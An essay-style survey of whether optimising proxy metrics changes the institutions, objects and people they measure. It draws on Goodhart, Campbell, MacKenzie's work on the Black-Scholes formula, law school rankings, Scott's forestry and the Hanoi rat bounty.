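# Whether optimising proxy metrics reshapes the social and technical world they measure

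## What a proxy metric is, and what it would mean for one to reshape the world

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something harder to measure. Governments use test scores to judge education, police forces use the share of crimes solved to judge detective work, and websites use clicks to judge whether a page was useful. The goal behind each metric is whatever the people who set it up care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. People often warn that proxy metrics become less accurate once somebody tries to raise them. It is less settled whether trying to raise them also changes the people, institutions and objects they describe.

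The effects of optimising a proxy metric depend a good deal on optimisation pressure, which is the strength with which rewards, selection or a search process favour higher values of the metric. This pressure is strong when a figure determines salaries and almost absent when the figure appears in a report that nobody reads. Under pressure, people may start gaming the proxy metric, which means raising it without improving what it stands for. Proxy failure occurs when the metric becomes a worse guide to the goal because people optimise it.

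Whether something counts as gaming depends on what the goal was, and people can dispute that. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind, for a fee that rose with each child's gain in test scores. According to Campbell, the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, then argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. By that definition, the proxy metric was the goal, so they had not gamed it. Most people who heard about it thought it was a scandal, because they had assumed the goal was education.

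### Where the warnings came from

The best-known warning about proxy metrics came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and many chose to target the stock of money, which they could manage more directly. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account, that each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular definition of money) whose past relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the aggregates that central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them to use them for control. He has since called this a throwaway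 line based on limited observation.

In Britain the regularity in question was an equation for the demand for money. Economists at the Bank assumed that the amount of money people want to hold, M*, depends on real income Y, the price level P and an interest rate r on competing assets:

ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + ln P + a₃ ln(1 + r)

Actual holdings then close a fixed share of the gap to M* in each quarter. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche fitted equations of this type to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for narrow money, M1, predicted reasonably well. The equation for broad money, M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error.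 The prediction of companies' M3 holdings for the third quarter of 1973 was off by more than 11%.

Hacche allowed that the equations might have been wrong from the start, or badly estimated, but gave most weight to a change in how the banks behaved. A 1971 reform had replaced direct controls on bank lending with market mechanisms, chiefly interest rates. *Competition and credit control* (2015), Goodhart's later reflections on the reform, calls it a decisive break. The big banks gave up their agreement on interest rates, began to bid against one another for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit in their own names. This made deposits more attractive to hold, but the old equation had no term for the interest they paid. Once Hacche added the rate on certificates of deposit for the period after 1971, the growth of M3 became easier to explain.

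M3 became a worse guide because bank deposits had become a different product, not because anyone had falsified the money figures. The founding case of proxy failure is therefore also a case of real change in the thing measured. It is much weaker evidence that *targeting* M3 caused the change. The authorities had money supply objectives from 1971, as *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* establishes, but they did not publish a target until five years later. A company treasurer in 1972 was responding to the interest rates on offer, and could hardly have been responding to an unpublished target. The objectives also did little to restrain the money supply, which had grown by 62 percent when the government in effect abandoned the policy in December 1973, according to *The Political Economy of Competition and Credit Control*, a University of Cambridge seminar abstract. Goodhart (1984), in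 *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper, describes the whole experience as troublesome.

The international pattern has its own weakness, because a central bank that picks the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record is partly picking one that was lucky, and such luck tends not to last. That aggregate's record would probably worsen more than the others' even if no bank or depositor reacted to the choice.

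The economist Robert Lucas supplied a theory for Goodhart's observation in 1976, in an argument now called the Lucas critique. People choose what to do based on the policy they face, so an equation estimated under one policy reflects the choices they made under that policy. When the policy changes, their choices change, and so do the equation's coefficients. An equation may therefore forecast very well for years and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy. The textbook example is the Phillips curve, the past tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment was low, which some economists mistook for a set of options a government could choose from. Goodhart thinks his own law contains the core of this argument and is slightly more general, because it also covers the people who set the target. They like to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct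 or look away when they notice somebody manipulating the outcome.

### Campbell's two claims

Campbell came to the same problem through the evaluation of social programmes and stated it as two laws, one about the indicator and one about the world it measures. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to track.

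Both occur in a case that Campbell took from Jerome Skolnick's study of American policing. Some cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Departments could raise it by failing to record complaints, which is corruption of the indicator. But Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. The metric had therefore affected how courts punished burglars, and better police record-keeping would not have fixed that.

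Campbell said that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The closest he came to testing the first law was comparing Chicago's vote count with its census. People trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. The comparison is suggestive, but Chicago's politics differed from its census-taking in many other ways. Using a metric does not always corrupt it, either. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) had pointed to American cost-of-living and unemployment indices that embarrassed the administrations that published them.

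Most people now know the warning as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence about the audit of British universities, drawing on an essay by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes between students less well as more of them are expected to get one. Writers usually credit the sentence to Goodhart; a column in Times Higher Education, for example, attributes a near-copy to him.

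Strathern's slogan covers only the first of Campbell's laws, that the measure goes bad. It leaves out what happens in the university or the police station. Someone could accept the slogan and still believe that life there had carried on as before. But Strathern (1997) wrote in *'Improving ratings'* that audit "does more than monitor", and she thought that it took on a life of its own. People who repeat the slogan leave out that half of her argument.

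### Five places where a change can occur

Campbell's second law is vague about what gets distorted. A metric can have an effect in at least five places, and Campbell's paper has an example of each.

- The record: police officers hold back a citizen's complaint until they have solved the crime.
- The allocation of effort: employment office staff, rated on the number of cases they handle, rush their interviews.
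- Who or what is selected: employment office staff, rated on the number of people they place in jobs, concentrate on the applicants who are easiest to place and neglect those who most need help.
- The design of institutions and objects: a Soviet nail factory with a production target in tonnes makes the largest nails it can.
- People's own aims and categories: American officers in Vietnam, rated on the number of enemy bodies left on the battlefield, come to treat having bodies to count as a military aim.

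Optimising a proxy metric can change only the record. Campbell cites several studies of President Nixon's publicised crackdown on crime which found that its main effect was on the crime statistics, because offences were under-recorded or downgraded to less serious classes. More often, the effects spread beyond the record. When the nail factory's managers altered their product, they also changed the supply for everybody who needed small nails.

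Changes in effort can be for the better. If the easiest way to raise a number is to do the job better, pressure on the number will improve the work, and that isn't gaming. Changes in aims are the hardest to establish, because an officer who wants bodies counted to get promoted and one who has come to believe that counting bodies *is* winning will file the same weekly report. Campbell blamed the body count for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai, but the anecdote is weak support for such a serious claim, since he offers no testimony about what Calley thought he was doing.

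The later literature uses the term "reactivity" when people change their behaviour because somebody measures or evaluates them. It uses the broader term "performativity" for any causal influence of a measure, model or prediction on the thing it describes.

### Reshaping as a comparison

A metric reshapes the world when it changes practices, institutions, objects or aims in ways that would not have occurred under a different metric, or under none. A change only in what is recorded does not count.

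A little notation shows why this is awkward. Write W₁(m) for the state of some school system or factory after the introduction of metric m, and W₁(m′) for its state at the same date if the old arrangement m′ had stayed in place. Reshaping is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe W₁(m′), so people tend to compare the present with the past, W₀(m′), and that comparison mixes two things together:

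W₁(m) − W₀(m′) = [W₁(m) − W₁(m′)] + [W₁(m′) − W₀(m′)]

The first bracket is reshaping. The second is whatever would have changed anyway, and it is seldom zero.

Campbell spent much of his paper on the second bracket. Reported sex crimes fell in Denmark after pornography became freely available, but one of the series was already falling markedly before then. The date of the change was also unclear, since hard-core magazines were easy to buy in 1965 but the sale of pornographic pictures became legal only in 1969. Citizens and policemen might also have grown more tolerant and reported less, so the researcher, Berl Kutchinsky, had to study their attitudes separately before he could conclude that child molestation had really declined. New administrations tend to change the record-keeping along with the policy, so the figures before and after no longer mean the same thing. Because of regression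 to the mean, a government that brings in a target after an unusually bad year will probably see a better year next, whatever it does about the target.

These difficulties call for a comparison group to stand in for the missing W₁(m′). To study Britain's 1967 crackdown on drunken driving, Campbell compared weekend nights with commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking. He also admired a study by Baldus of laws requiring the estates of dead welfare recipients to repay the state. Baldus collected about 40 cases in which American states had introduced such a law and about 40 in which they had dropped one, and for each looked for a comparable state nearby that had not changed its law. A new league table or bonus scheme poses the same problem of inference, even though none of the policies above was a metric.

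A proxy's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. A changed-objective comparison replaces only the objective and keeps the optimiser and the population fixed. Soviet factories give a rough example. Factories with targets in roubles kept to a single product to avoid the cost of retooling. Those with targets in tonnes made the heaviest items, and those with targets in units made the easiest ones, such as the smallest nails. Campbell drew on reviews of the Soviet literature, not a controlled trial, but if the reports are right, the choice of metric determined which nails were in short supply.

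A proxy metric can also be compared with having no metric, a baseline people easily romanticise. Before the body count, the American and South Vietnamese armies published estimates of enemy dead that Campbell calls unverifiable and unbelievably large. The military introduced the count as a more conservative figure that someone could check. It may at first have improved the record, but it was a worse goal to fight for than the older one of controlling territory.

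There are four views on this question. The first is that measures reshape what they measure, so that a ranking or a model helps produce the world it is meant to describe. The second, which draws on formal models of proxy failure, is mainly concerned with how optimising a proxy metric makes it diverge from its goal. The third treats the influence of a metric or a prediction on its population as a quantity that researchers can model, measure and even steer. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that reshaping occurs within limits and that people who write about metrics often exaggerate it.

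## The view that measures remake what they measure

The boldest statement of this view comes from the French sociologist Michel Callon, writing about economics. He thinks that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy", so it matters what people can do with a theory as well as whether it is accurate. He counts accounting, marketing and traders' calculating tools as economics, along with the work of professors.

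The idea goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out in the 1950s that people use some sentences to do things instead of reporting them. Somebody who says "I apologise" has made an apology. This works only under the right conditions. A medieval king could outlaw a man by declaration only while enough people accepted his right to do it. Equations have no such authority, and MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, concede to Austin's followers that a model affects a market only through ordinary causes, which are often hard to trace.

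*Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007), a collection of studies of Callon's idea, gives the example of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that a share's price already reflects all the available information about it. If so, trying to beat the market is pointless, an idea that helped inspire index funds, which hold a broad basket of shares. When economists tested the hypothesis, they fairly often found anomalies, meaning trading strategies that would have beaten the market. Some of these economists, or people they knew in finance, then traded on the anomalies. This trading tended to shrink or eliminate them, which made the hypothesis truer.

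Callon defends the view that economics can change how firms behave with an argument from two economists, Gerald Faulhaber and William Baumol. Economists can object that competition already pushes firms towards whatever is most profitable, so an economist who writes down the best formula is describing what firms would do anyway, just as Newton's laws describe how apples fall without changing it. But if competition could make firms act on the discoveries of future economists, it should also make them act on the discoveries of future chemists and engineers, and it plainly doesn't. The argument is a good one, but it doesn't show how often economics changes behaviour. Faulhaber and Baumol studied nine innovations and found that economists had invented some of them but had only refined or spread others.

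### Four kinds of performativity

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, made Callon's claim easier to test by splitting it up. In his chapter of the collection, MacKenzie distinguishes four things that someone might mean by calling a piece of economics performative:

- Generic performativity: people use it in economic practice.
- Effective performativity: their use of it makes a difference, so that economic life differs from what it would have been without it.
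- Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: the difference makes economic life more like the theory's description of it.
- Counterperformativity: the difference makes economic life less like the description.

Anyone can establish generic performativity by watching people at work. Effective performativity is close to reshaping and just as hard to establish. Barnes's example of a self-fulfilling belief was money. A dollar bill is money because people believe it is and therefore treat it as money.

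In Barnesian performativity, a description becomes more accurate as people rely on it, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Goodhart's law. If this happens, a measure can be accurate and still have changed what it measures.

### What traders did with the Black-Scholes formula

MacKenzie's main case is the pricing of options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy something, typically a block of 100 shares, at a fixed "strike" price on or before a given date. People had traded options for centuries without an agreed way to price them. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a solution, which their colleague Robert Merton refined. For a call option on one share that pays no dividend, with exercise allowed only on the final date, the price is:

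C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the strike price, r the interest rate on a riskless loan, T the time left in years, N the cumulative normal distribution, and σ the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates.

The formula comes from an argument about hedging. Someone who sells a call option can buy just enough of the shares to cancel the effect of a small movement in the share price. If they keep adjusting this holding as the share price moves, they bear no risk, so they should earn the riskless rate of interest. Only one option price makes that true. At any other price, traders could make a riskless profit, and their trading would move the option's price until the opportunity disappeared. The argument needs some unrealistic assumptions, including free and continuous trading and share prices that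 never jump.

Every input except volatility is easy to look up. For an option on a $100 share with a strike price of $100, six months to run and an interest rate of 5%, the formula gives a price of about $6.90 if volatility is 20% a year and about $9.60 if it is 30%. A trader can also run the formula backwards to find that an option selling for $9.60 has an "implied volatility" of 30%.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, who worked at a securities firm, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the first day, and he found that options were selling for 30 to 40% more than those prices. He rang Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked the figures with Merton and insisted that the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money, since he could now sell overpriced options.

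Few traders on the floor could use a computer, and calculators were too slow, so the formula reached them mainly on paper. Black sold monthly sheets of theoretical prices, which traders rolled up and glanced at between deals. In 1975 the sheets for 100 stocks, with three estimates of volatility for each, cost $300 a month. The sheets also gave each option's delta, the number of shares the option's seller needed to hold as a hedge. When the economist Mark Rubinstein went to trade on a new options market in San Francisco in 1976, he compared the prices on the screen with those on the sheet and found them identical, an unusually close match.

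Black told his subscribers how to profit when market prices differed from those on his sheets. In a practice called spreading, a trader bought an option that was cheap by the formula and sold another on the same share that was expensive. The options' deltas determined the proportions. If a January option had a delta of 15 and an April option a delta of 30, the trader would balance two January contracts against each April one, so that small movements in the share price would hardly affect the combined position.

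The formula also affected traders who had never accepted it. Those who thought its prices too low had to match them or lose business to traders who believed in it. If a trader went bankrupt, the firm that guaranteed his trades had to pay, and some of these firms used the formula's deltas to check their traders' risk.

### How far prices moved towards the formula, and what happened in 1987

If the formula is correct, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, so a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line. Rubinstein tested this on part of a database of nearly all the price quotations and transactions at the Chicago exchange between August 1976 and August 1978. For each matched pair of options, he found the volatility that brought the formula closest to both prices, then measured the remaining gap. The gap was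 typically about 2% for options that differed only in strike price, and about 1% for the options on share indices that began trading in 1983.

The model had fitted prices poorly a few years earlier. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the fit improved because markets changed in ways that made option theory's assumptions more accurate, and because traders used the theory in arbitrage, the business of exploiting price gaps. In their view, the theory had not discovered an existing pattern. The best evidence is that Rubinstein's test resembled the practice of spreading. He looked for departures from the flat line. Traders had used Black's sheets to find the same departures and profit from them, and each time they bought the cheap option and sold the expensive one, they pushed the line a little flatter.

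MacKenzie rightly calls this evidence circumstantial. Later studies found that option prices had broadly followed the formula's pattern before anyone wrote it down. The formula also appeared in the same spring that the new exchange opened. The exchange let professionals compete over standard contracts for the first time, and that competition alone would have lowered prices. Trading costs, which are zero in the model, fell partly because the New York Stock Exchange had to abolish fixed commissions in 1975. Nobody can separate these causes from the effect of the sheets with much confidence.

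Traders came to use implied volatility, which cannot be calculated without an option-pricing model, as their ordinary way of comparing options. At the Chicago firm O'Connor and Associates, traders on the floor would signal that they could buy options on one oil company "on a 15", and those upstairs would tell them to wait because a colleague in San Francisco could buy another oil company on a 13. The firm's managers talked about buying and selling volatility, which people could later trade directly. The Black-Scholes formula also helped to make the business respectable. One regulator had compared options to marijuana and thalidomide, and a former lawyer for the Chicago exchange recalled that Black-Scholes made the charge of gambling fall away. These changes in the design of an institution and in the categories its members use are easier to establish than the movement of prices towards the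 formula, which is a reasonable inference.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall ever. S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date, fell by 29%. Under the model's assumptions about share prices, the probability of a fall that large was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. After the crash the flat line disappeared, and it has not returned. Implied volatility now varies with the strike price, a pattern known as the skew. The formula's statistical errors don't fully explain the size of the skew, and MacKenzie thinks it partly reflects traders' fear of another crash.

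The formula may have helped to cause the crash that discredited it. In the 1980s many large investors bought "portfolio insurance", which used option theory to set a minimum value for their shareholdings. It required them to sell more and more shares as prices fell. When many investors do this at once, their selling lowers prices further, which obliges them to sell again. Hayne Leland, the adviser who invented the technique, reported that his firm's trader feared that making all the required sales would drive prices to zero. An official inquiry treated these sales as a major part of the crash, but nobody has been able to measure how much they contributed. If they did make the crash worse, this is an example of counterperformativity, because hedging based on the model produced the kind of price movement that the model treated as almost impossible.

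The skew has lasted since traders settled on it after 1987, so the flat line was never the only way a mature market could price options. This also helps to answer sceptics who say that the formula fitted earlier prices simply because it was correct. It doesn't mean that traders could have made *any* formula come true by believing in it. Users of a bad formula would soon have dropped it, because it would have given other people easy profits at their expense.

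MacKenzie and Bamford also discuss credit ratings, which are a much closer case of optimising a proxy metric than Black-Scholes, a pricing model whose output nobody earned a bonus for increasing. A credit rating is a proxy for the safety of a loan. Before 2007 the rating agencies published the software they used to rate bundles of mortgages and other debts, and banks used it to search for the bundle with the highest yield that would still get a high rating. Some banks automated the search. Because risky borrowers pay more, this amounted to looking for the riskiest debts that would still be rated highly. The quality of the debts in these bundles worsened while the ratings stayed much the same, and lenders became more reckless because they could sell on any loan they made. In 2006 Standard & Poor's was assuming default rates for securities backed by subprime mortgages that turned out to be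 about a hundred times too low.

People optimised the rating by designing new securities and choosing different borrowers, which made it a worse guide and also changed what it measured. On this account, the agencies' assumptions were defensible given past experience until people exploited them. That is plausible, but the fall in American house prices would have caused many defaults anyway.

People can also put counterperformativity to good use. The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees US options trades, decides how much money traders must deposit by using a family of models in which extreme price movements are common. It adopted these models to reduce the risk of the collapse that such movements could cause.

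### Law schools under a single ranking

The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools every year, and for a long time its ranking was by far the most influential. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the ranking's effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), using well over a hundred interviews with deans, other administrators and faculty. At the time, surveys of a school's reputation among academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of its score. Most of the rest came from figures such as students' scores on the LSAT, the standard admission test, and the proportion of graduates with jobs.

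Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The academics and lawyers who fill in the reputation survey know little about most of the schools on it, so they are likely to rely on what they remember of last year's ranking. Applicants also use the ranking, so a school that slips a few places, perhaps because of a tiny difference in its score, loses some of its strongest applicants, and its test scores then fall. *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), by Sauder and Ryon Lancaster, compared changes in rank with later admissions figures and found that a school's rank affected the number and quality of its applications. The evidence for this link therefore doesn't rest only on what administrators said.

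The other mechanism is commensuration, or turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. One law school may train public defenders for its own city and another may train corporate lawyers for Wall Street. Once both have a score, one ranks above the other, and anyone can see by how much. The ranking leaves out whatever the formula doesn't measure. It also links schools that previously had little to do with each other, so a dean in Ohio begins to worry about a school in Oregon.

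The interviews describe changes in most parts of a law school's work:

- Budgets: schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores, and spent more on glossy brochures for the academics who filled in the reputation survey.
- Admissions: staff gave more weight to the LSAT, and some schools steered applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, whose students did not count towards the published median.
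- Jobs: careers staff spent time chasing graduates for their employment status that they would otherwise have spent advising students, and some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary work.
- Missions: schools that had set out to serve working adults or minority applicants found that the ranking penalised them for it, and their administrators felt pressure to become more like everyone else.

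This study has examples of all five places where a change can occur. The part-time programmes partly changed the record, because a school could improve its published median without changing whom it taught. The scholarships changed who could afford to go where. Careers officers redirected their effort, and the brochures and new programmes changed the institution itself.

The evidence about aims is weaker because it rests on what people told an interviewer. In *The Discipline of Rankings*, Sauder and Espeland argue that administrators came to discipline themselves. They were anxious about the ranking and drawn in by the chance of manipulating it, and even resisting it kept their attention on it. Organisations often satisfy outside evaluators with paperwork and carry on as before, but law schools could not. Sauder and Espeland attribute this to constant surveillance and a common standard of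 what a normal school looks like. Espeland (2016) later added two mechanisms. In reverse engineering, people take the score apart to find which component they could raise. In emotional attachment, they come to care about the number itself. An administrator who moves scholarship money may be doing either, and we can't tell which from the budget.

There is no group of unranked American law schools to compare these with. Schools valued high test scores before the ranking existed, and some of the shift in scholarships might have happened without it. Administrators also have a reason to blame a magazine for decisions unpopular with their colleagues. Business schools offer a partial comparison, because several publications rank them by different formulas. In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland argued that a business school that does badly in one ranking can point to another, so each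 formula has less power over it. Business and law schools differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the effects came from having one dominant ranking. The magazine's later changes to its formula offer a more direct test.

### People and land that change to fit a category

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for a similar process that can happen without a score. Unlike quarks, people can learn how others have classified them and behave differently because of it. If enough of them do, the old description of the class stops being accurate and experts have to revise it, which changes what the next person learns.

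Hacking's best-known example was multiple personality disorder. In the early 1970s American psychiatrists regarded it as a rare curiosity, but by the mid-1980s they were thought to have diagnosed about six thousand patients. Early patients typically had two or three personalities, but Hacking reported that within about a decade the average was 17. As patients produced more dramatic symptoms, doctors came to expect them, and new patients learned from doctors, books and television what to expect.

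Hacking's case shows a change in how people understood themselves and in the category experts applied to them. It doesn't settle how much of the increase was new behaviour, because doctors who are looking for a condition will also recognise cases they would once have missed. Nobody was optimising a number, so the case shows that classifying people can change them even when there is almost no optimisation pressure.

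The owners of a forest can replant it to suit their measurements, even though trees cannot react to being classified. James Scott, an American political scientist, described an example in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony cared about a forest mainly for the revenue from its timber. To estimate that revenue, they sent out teams to count the trees by size, then calculated the yield using tables based on a standard tree. Natural forests were hard to fit into these tables because they mixed species and ages. Foresters therefore planted new forests that fitted the tables, with a single species, often Norway spruce, all of the same age and in straight rows, and cleared away the undergrowth.

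These forests did very well at first because the first generation of trees lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The second generation, many decades later, grew less well, and Scott cites an estimate that yields fell by 20 to 30%. Peasants had much earlier lost the grazing, food, firewood and medicines that the old forest gave them, none of which appeared in the tables.

Scott tells a similar story about farmland. In many villages, families held scattered strips, shared the pasture and had rights that changed with the season. No tax map could record all this. Across much of Europe, and later in the colonies, governments pressed for a system in which each plot had one owner and a fixed boundary, because it was much easier to map and tax. Where they succeeded, the map became more accurate because the village had changed to match it, which MacKenzie would call Barnesian performativity.

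The forest may have changed because of the goal of making money from timber rather than the way officials measured it, since a landowner with that goal might have planted rows of spruce without any tables. Scott's example of the French tax on doors and windows is less open to this doubt. An inspector could not easily measure the size of every house, so from the 1790s the state counted the openings and taxed those. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and they had no obvious other reason to do so. Scott infers that their health suffered for more than a century as a result.

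### When the measure becomes the aim

None of these people need have changed what they cared about. The peasant with the bricked-up window still liked daylight. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes people who do come to want something different. In what he calls "value capture", someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up pacing round the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps.

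Nguyen argues that a person who adopts a ready-made measure hands over the job of working out what matters to them, though he doesn't think numbers are always bad guides. An institution needs a measure that thousands of people can apply in the same way, so the measure will leave out whatever is particular to any one of them. His example is Espeland and Sauder's law schools. Applicants might once have had to ask themselves what sort of lawyer they wanted to be, but with a ranking they can skip the question and go to the highest-placed school that will take them. Some of them may have asked it and concluded that they wanted prestige, which the ranking measures quite well. Nguyen offers a philosophical argument with illustrations and doesn't estimate how common value capture is.

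Accounting researchers have looked for a similar effect in the laboratory, which they call "surrogation". A manager surrogates when she loses sight of the strategy a measure stands for and acts as though the measure were the strategy. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler asked people to play managers in a firm with a strategy and some measures of it, and varied how the managers' pay depended on those measures. Managers were more inclined to surrogate when their pay depended on a measure, but less so when it depended on several measures of the same objective instead of one. The researchers' explanation is that having several measures reminds people that none of them is the whole strategy. In a later experiment, they found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

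In these experiments, unlike in the historical cases, the researcher changes the measure and holds most other things constant. They show that pay can affect how people think about a measure during a short exercise, but it would take years to establish that a working manager's aims change for good.

Surrogation is much harder to tell from gaming outside the laboratory. In a 2019 Harvard Business Review article, Tayler and Michael Harris presented the American bank Wells Fargo as a case of surrogation. The bank's strategy was to build long relationships with its customers, and it measured this by the number of products each customer held. Its staff opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. But an employee who opens a false account because her manager has threatened her job is gaming the measure, since she knows the account does nothing for the customer. If anybody at Wells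 Fargo confused the number of accounts with the relationship, it was more likely the executives who set the targets.

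## The view that optimised proxies come apart from their goals

The number of accounts per customer became a bad guide to Wells Fargo's relationships with its customers once staff's jobs depended on it, whatever the staff thought they were doing. Some writers are more interested in this failure than in what the metric does to people. They ask why a proxy metric stops tracking its goal when somebody optimises it, and whether one explanation can cover bank clerks, peacocks and computer programs.

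*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes every case with the same four parts: a regulator, its goal, the agents, and the proxy by which the regulator rewards or selects them. In a school system, the regulator is the government, the goal is education, the agents are teachers and the proxy is the test score. The description also applies to cases without humans. Peahens choose mates by their plumage, so the peahens are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents, and plumage is a proxy for the quality of the offspring.

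Regulators need proxies partly because they can't foresee all the consequences of an agent's actions. They also have to choose between agents, which means ranking them on a single scale. Oliver Braganza gives an example in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. Ideally, a journal would know before accepting a result whether other scientists will be able to replicate it, but nobody knows this when the editor has to decide.

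The four researchers argue that a pressure towards proxy failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do little for the goal. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by teaching the subject well or by drilling old exam papers. The government hopes that rewarding high scores will produce more good teaching, but the rewards also produce more drilling, and may produce mostly drilling if it takes less effort. Drilling may also take time from lessons that were good for the children but never affected their scores.

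A proxy can diverge from its goal without anyone intending to cheat. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, so the newborns have to race to reach one. Speed is the mother's proxy for a healthy infant. According to John and colleagues, marsupial infants have evolved exceptionally strong forearms, and an otherwise weak infant with strong forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown more evenly. If they are right, selection on the proxy has changed the animals' bodies and made the race a worse test of health.

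Their claim is weaker than the slogan about measures and targets. They don't say that the pressure guarantees failure, and what they call failure is often only a partial divergence between proxy and goal. Some proxies depend so directly on the goal that agents can't fake them. Others rise for everyone but stay informative, because what matters is how agents compare with one another. In a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza adds that competition limits the damage. A firm whose internal targets led it to make unusable products would go out of business, and its managers know this. If a sales department rewards its staff for the number of calls they make, they may cut short calls that would have led to a sale, but somebody will eventually notice the falling revenue.

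This protects the firm's profits, but Braganza points out that profits are themselves only a proxy for welfare. The long list of constraints also makes the account hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any proxy that still tracks its goal by finding something that constrained it. John and colleagues admit that nobody has rigorously tested the link between complexity and failure, and that they have no formal model of the mechanism they propose.

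### The rats of Hanoi

The dead rats in the paper's title come from Hanoi, where French officials feared bubonic plague in the spring of 1902 and paid rat catchers for each corpse. Deliveries rose exponentially, but the number of rats underground didn't seem to fall, and the heaps of corpses became a nuisance. The officials then offered anyone in the city one cent per tail instead. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Then people noticed live rats without tails, presumably released to breed, and some residents had begun to farm rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their worthless rats and the rat population surged.

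In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, the social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols blames the goal in this story, which they take from the historian Michael Vann, although people usually tell it as one about a badly chosen proxy. The French had built sewers that were ideal for rats in a tropical climate, then sent local people into the filth to collect the dead ones. He sees the bounty as one of many exploitative practices in an impossible project, building a new France in Asia. In his view, the residents who gamed it were keeping everyone happy under rules that nobody could satisfy. He cites his own experiment, in which people could earn money by lying about a coin toss. They lied when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when they were clear and fair.

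A laboratory coin toss is very different from colonial Hanoi, but the order of events there gives some support to the view that the goal was impossible. The officials paid for corpses before they paid for tails. A corpse, unlike a tail, proves that a rat is dead, yet the number of rats didn't seem to fall even then. An impossible goal doesn't explain the rat farms, though, because people breed rats for their tails only if somebody is buying tails. Another commentary, *Proxies, heuristics, and goal alignment*, explains the farms more simply: residents wanted a steady income more than they wanted fewer rats. Choosing a different proxy would not have solved that problem.

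The farms are a clear example of reshaping. The size of the rat population is a weaker example, because the sewers would have been full of rats even without a bounty.

### The proxy treadmill

The officials in Hanoi changed their metric once and then gave up. Regulators often keep going by demanding higher scores or adding new measures, and agents then look for ways around them. John and colleagues call this arms race the "proxy treadmill", a term that one of them, Dakota McCoy, had introduced with the biologist David Haig. They expect the proxies to keep breaking down, the required scores to keep rising, and the measures to become more elaborate.

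McCoy and Haig's original example is pregnancy in primates and horses. They argue that in early pregnancy, a mother's body used luteinising hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and mothers' bodies came to require more of the hormone. After several rounds of this, embryos now produce enormous amounts, in a form that stays in the blood longer. Universities have a similar treadmill, in which new publication metrics keep appearing because academics have learned to manipulate the old ones.

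It is hard for one regulator to stop inflating a metric when others continue. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own, but no other university followed, its students began to rank it lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. Inflated grades can therefore stay in use for years after they have come to provide little information about students.

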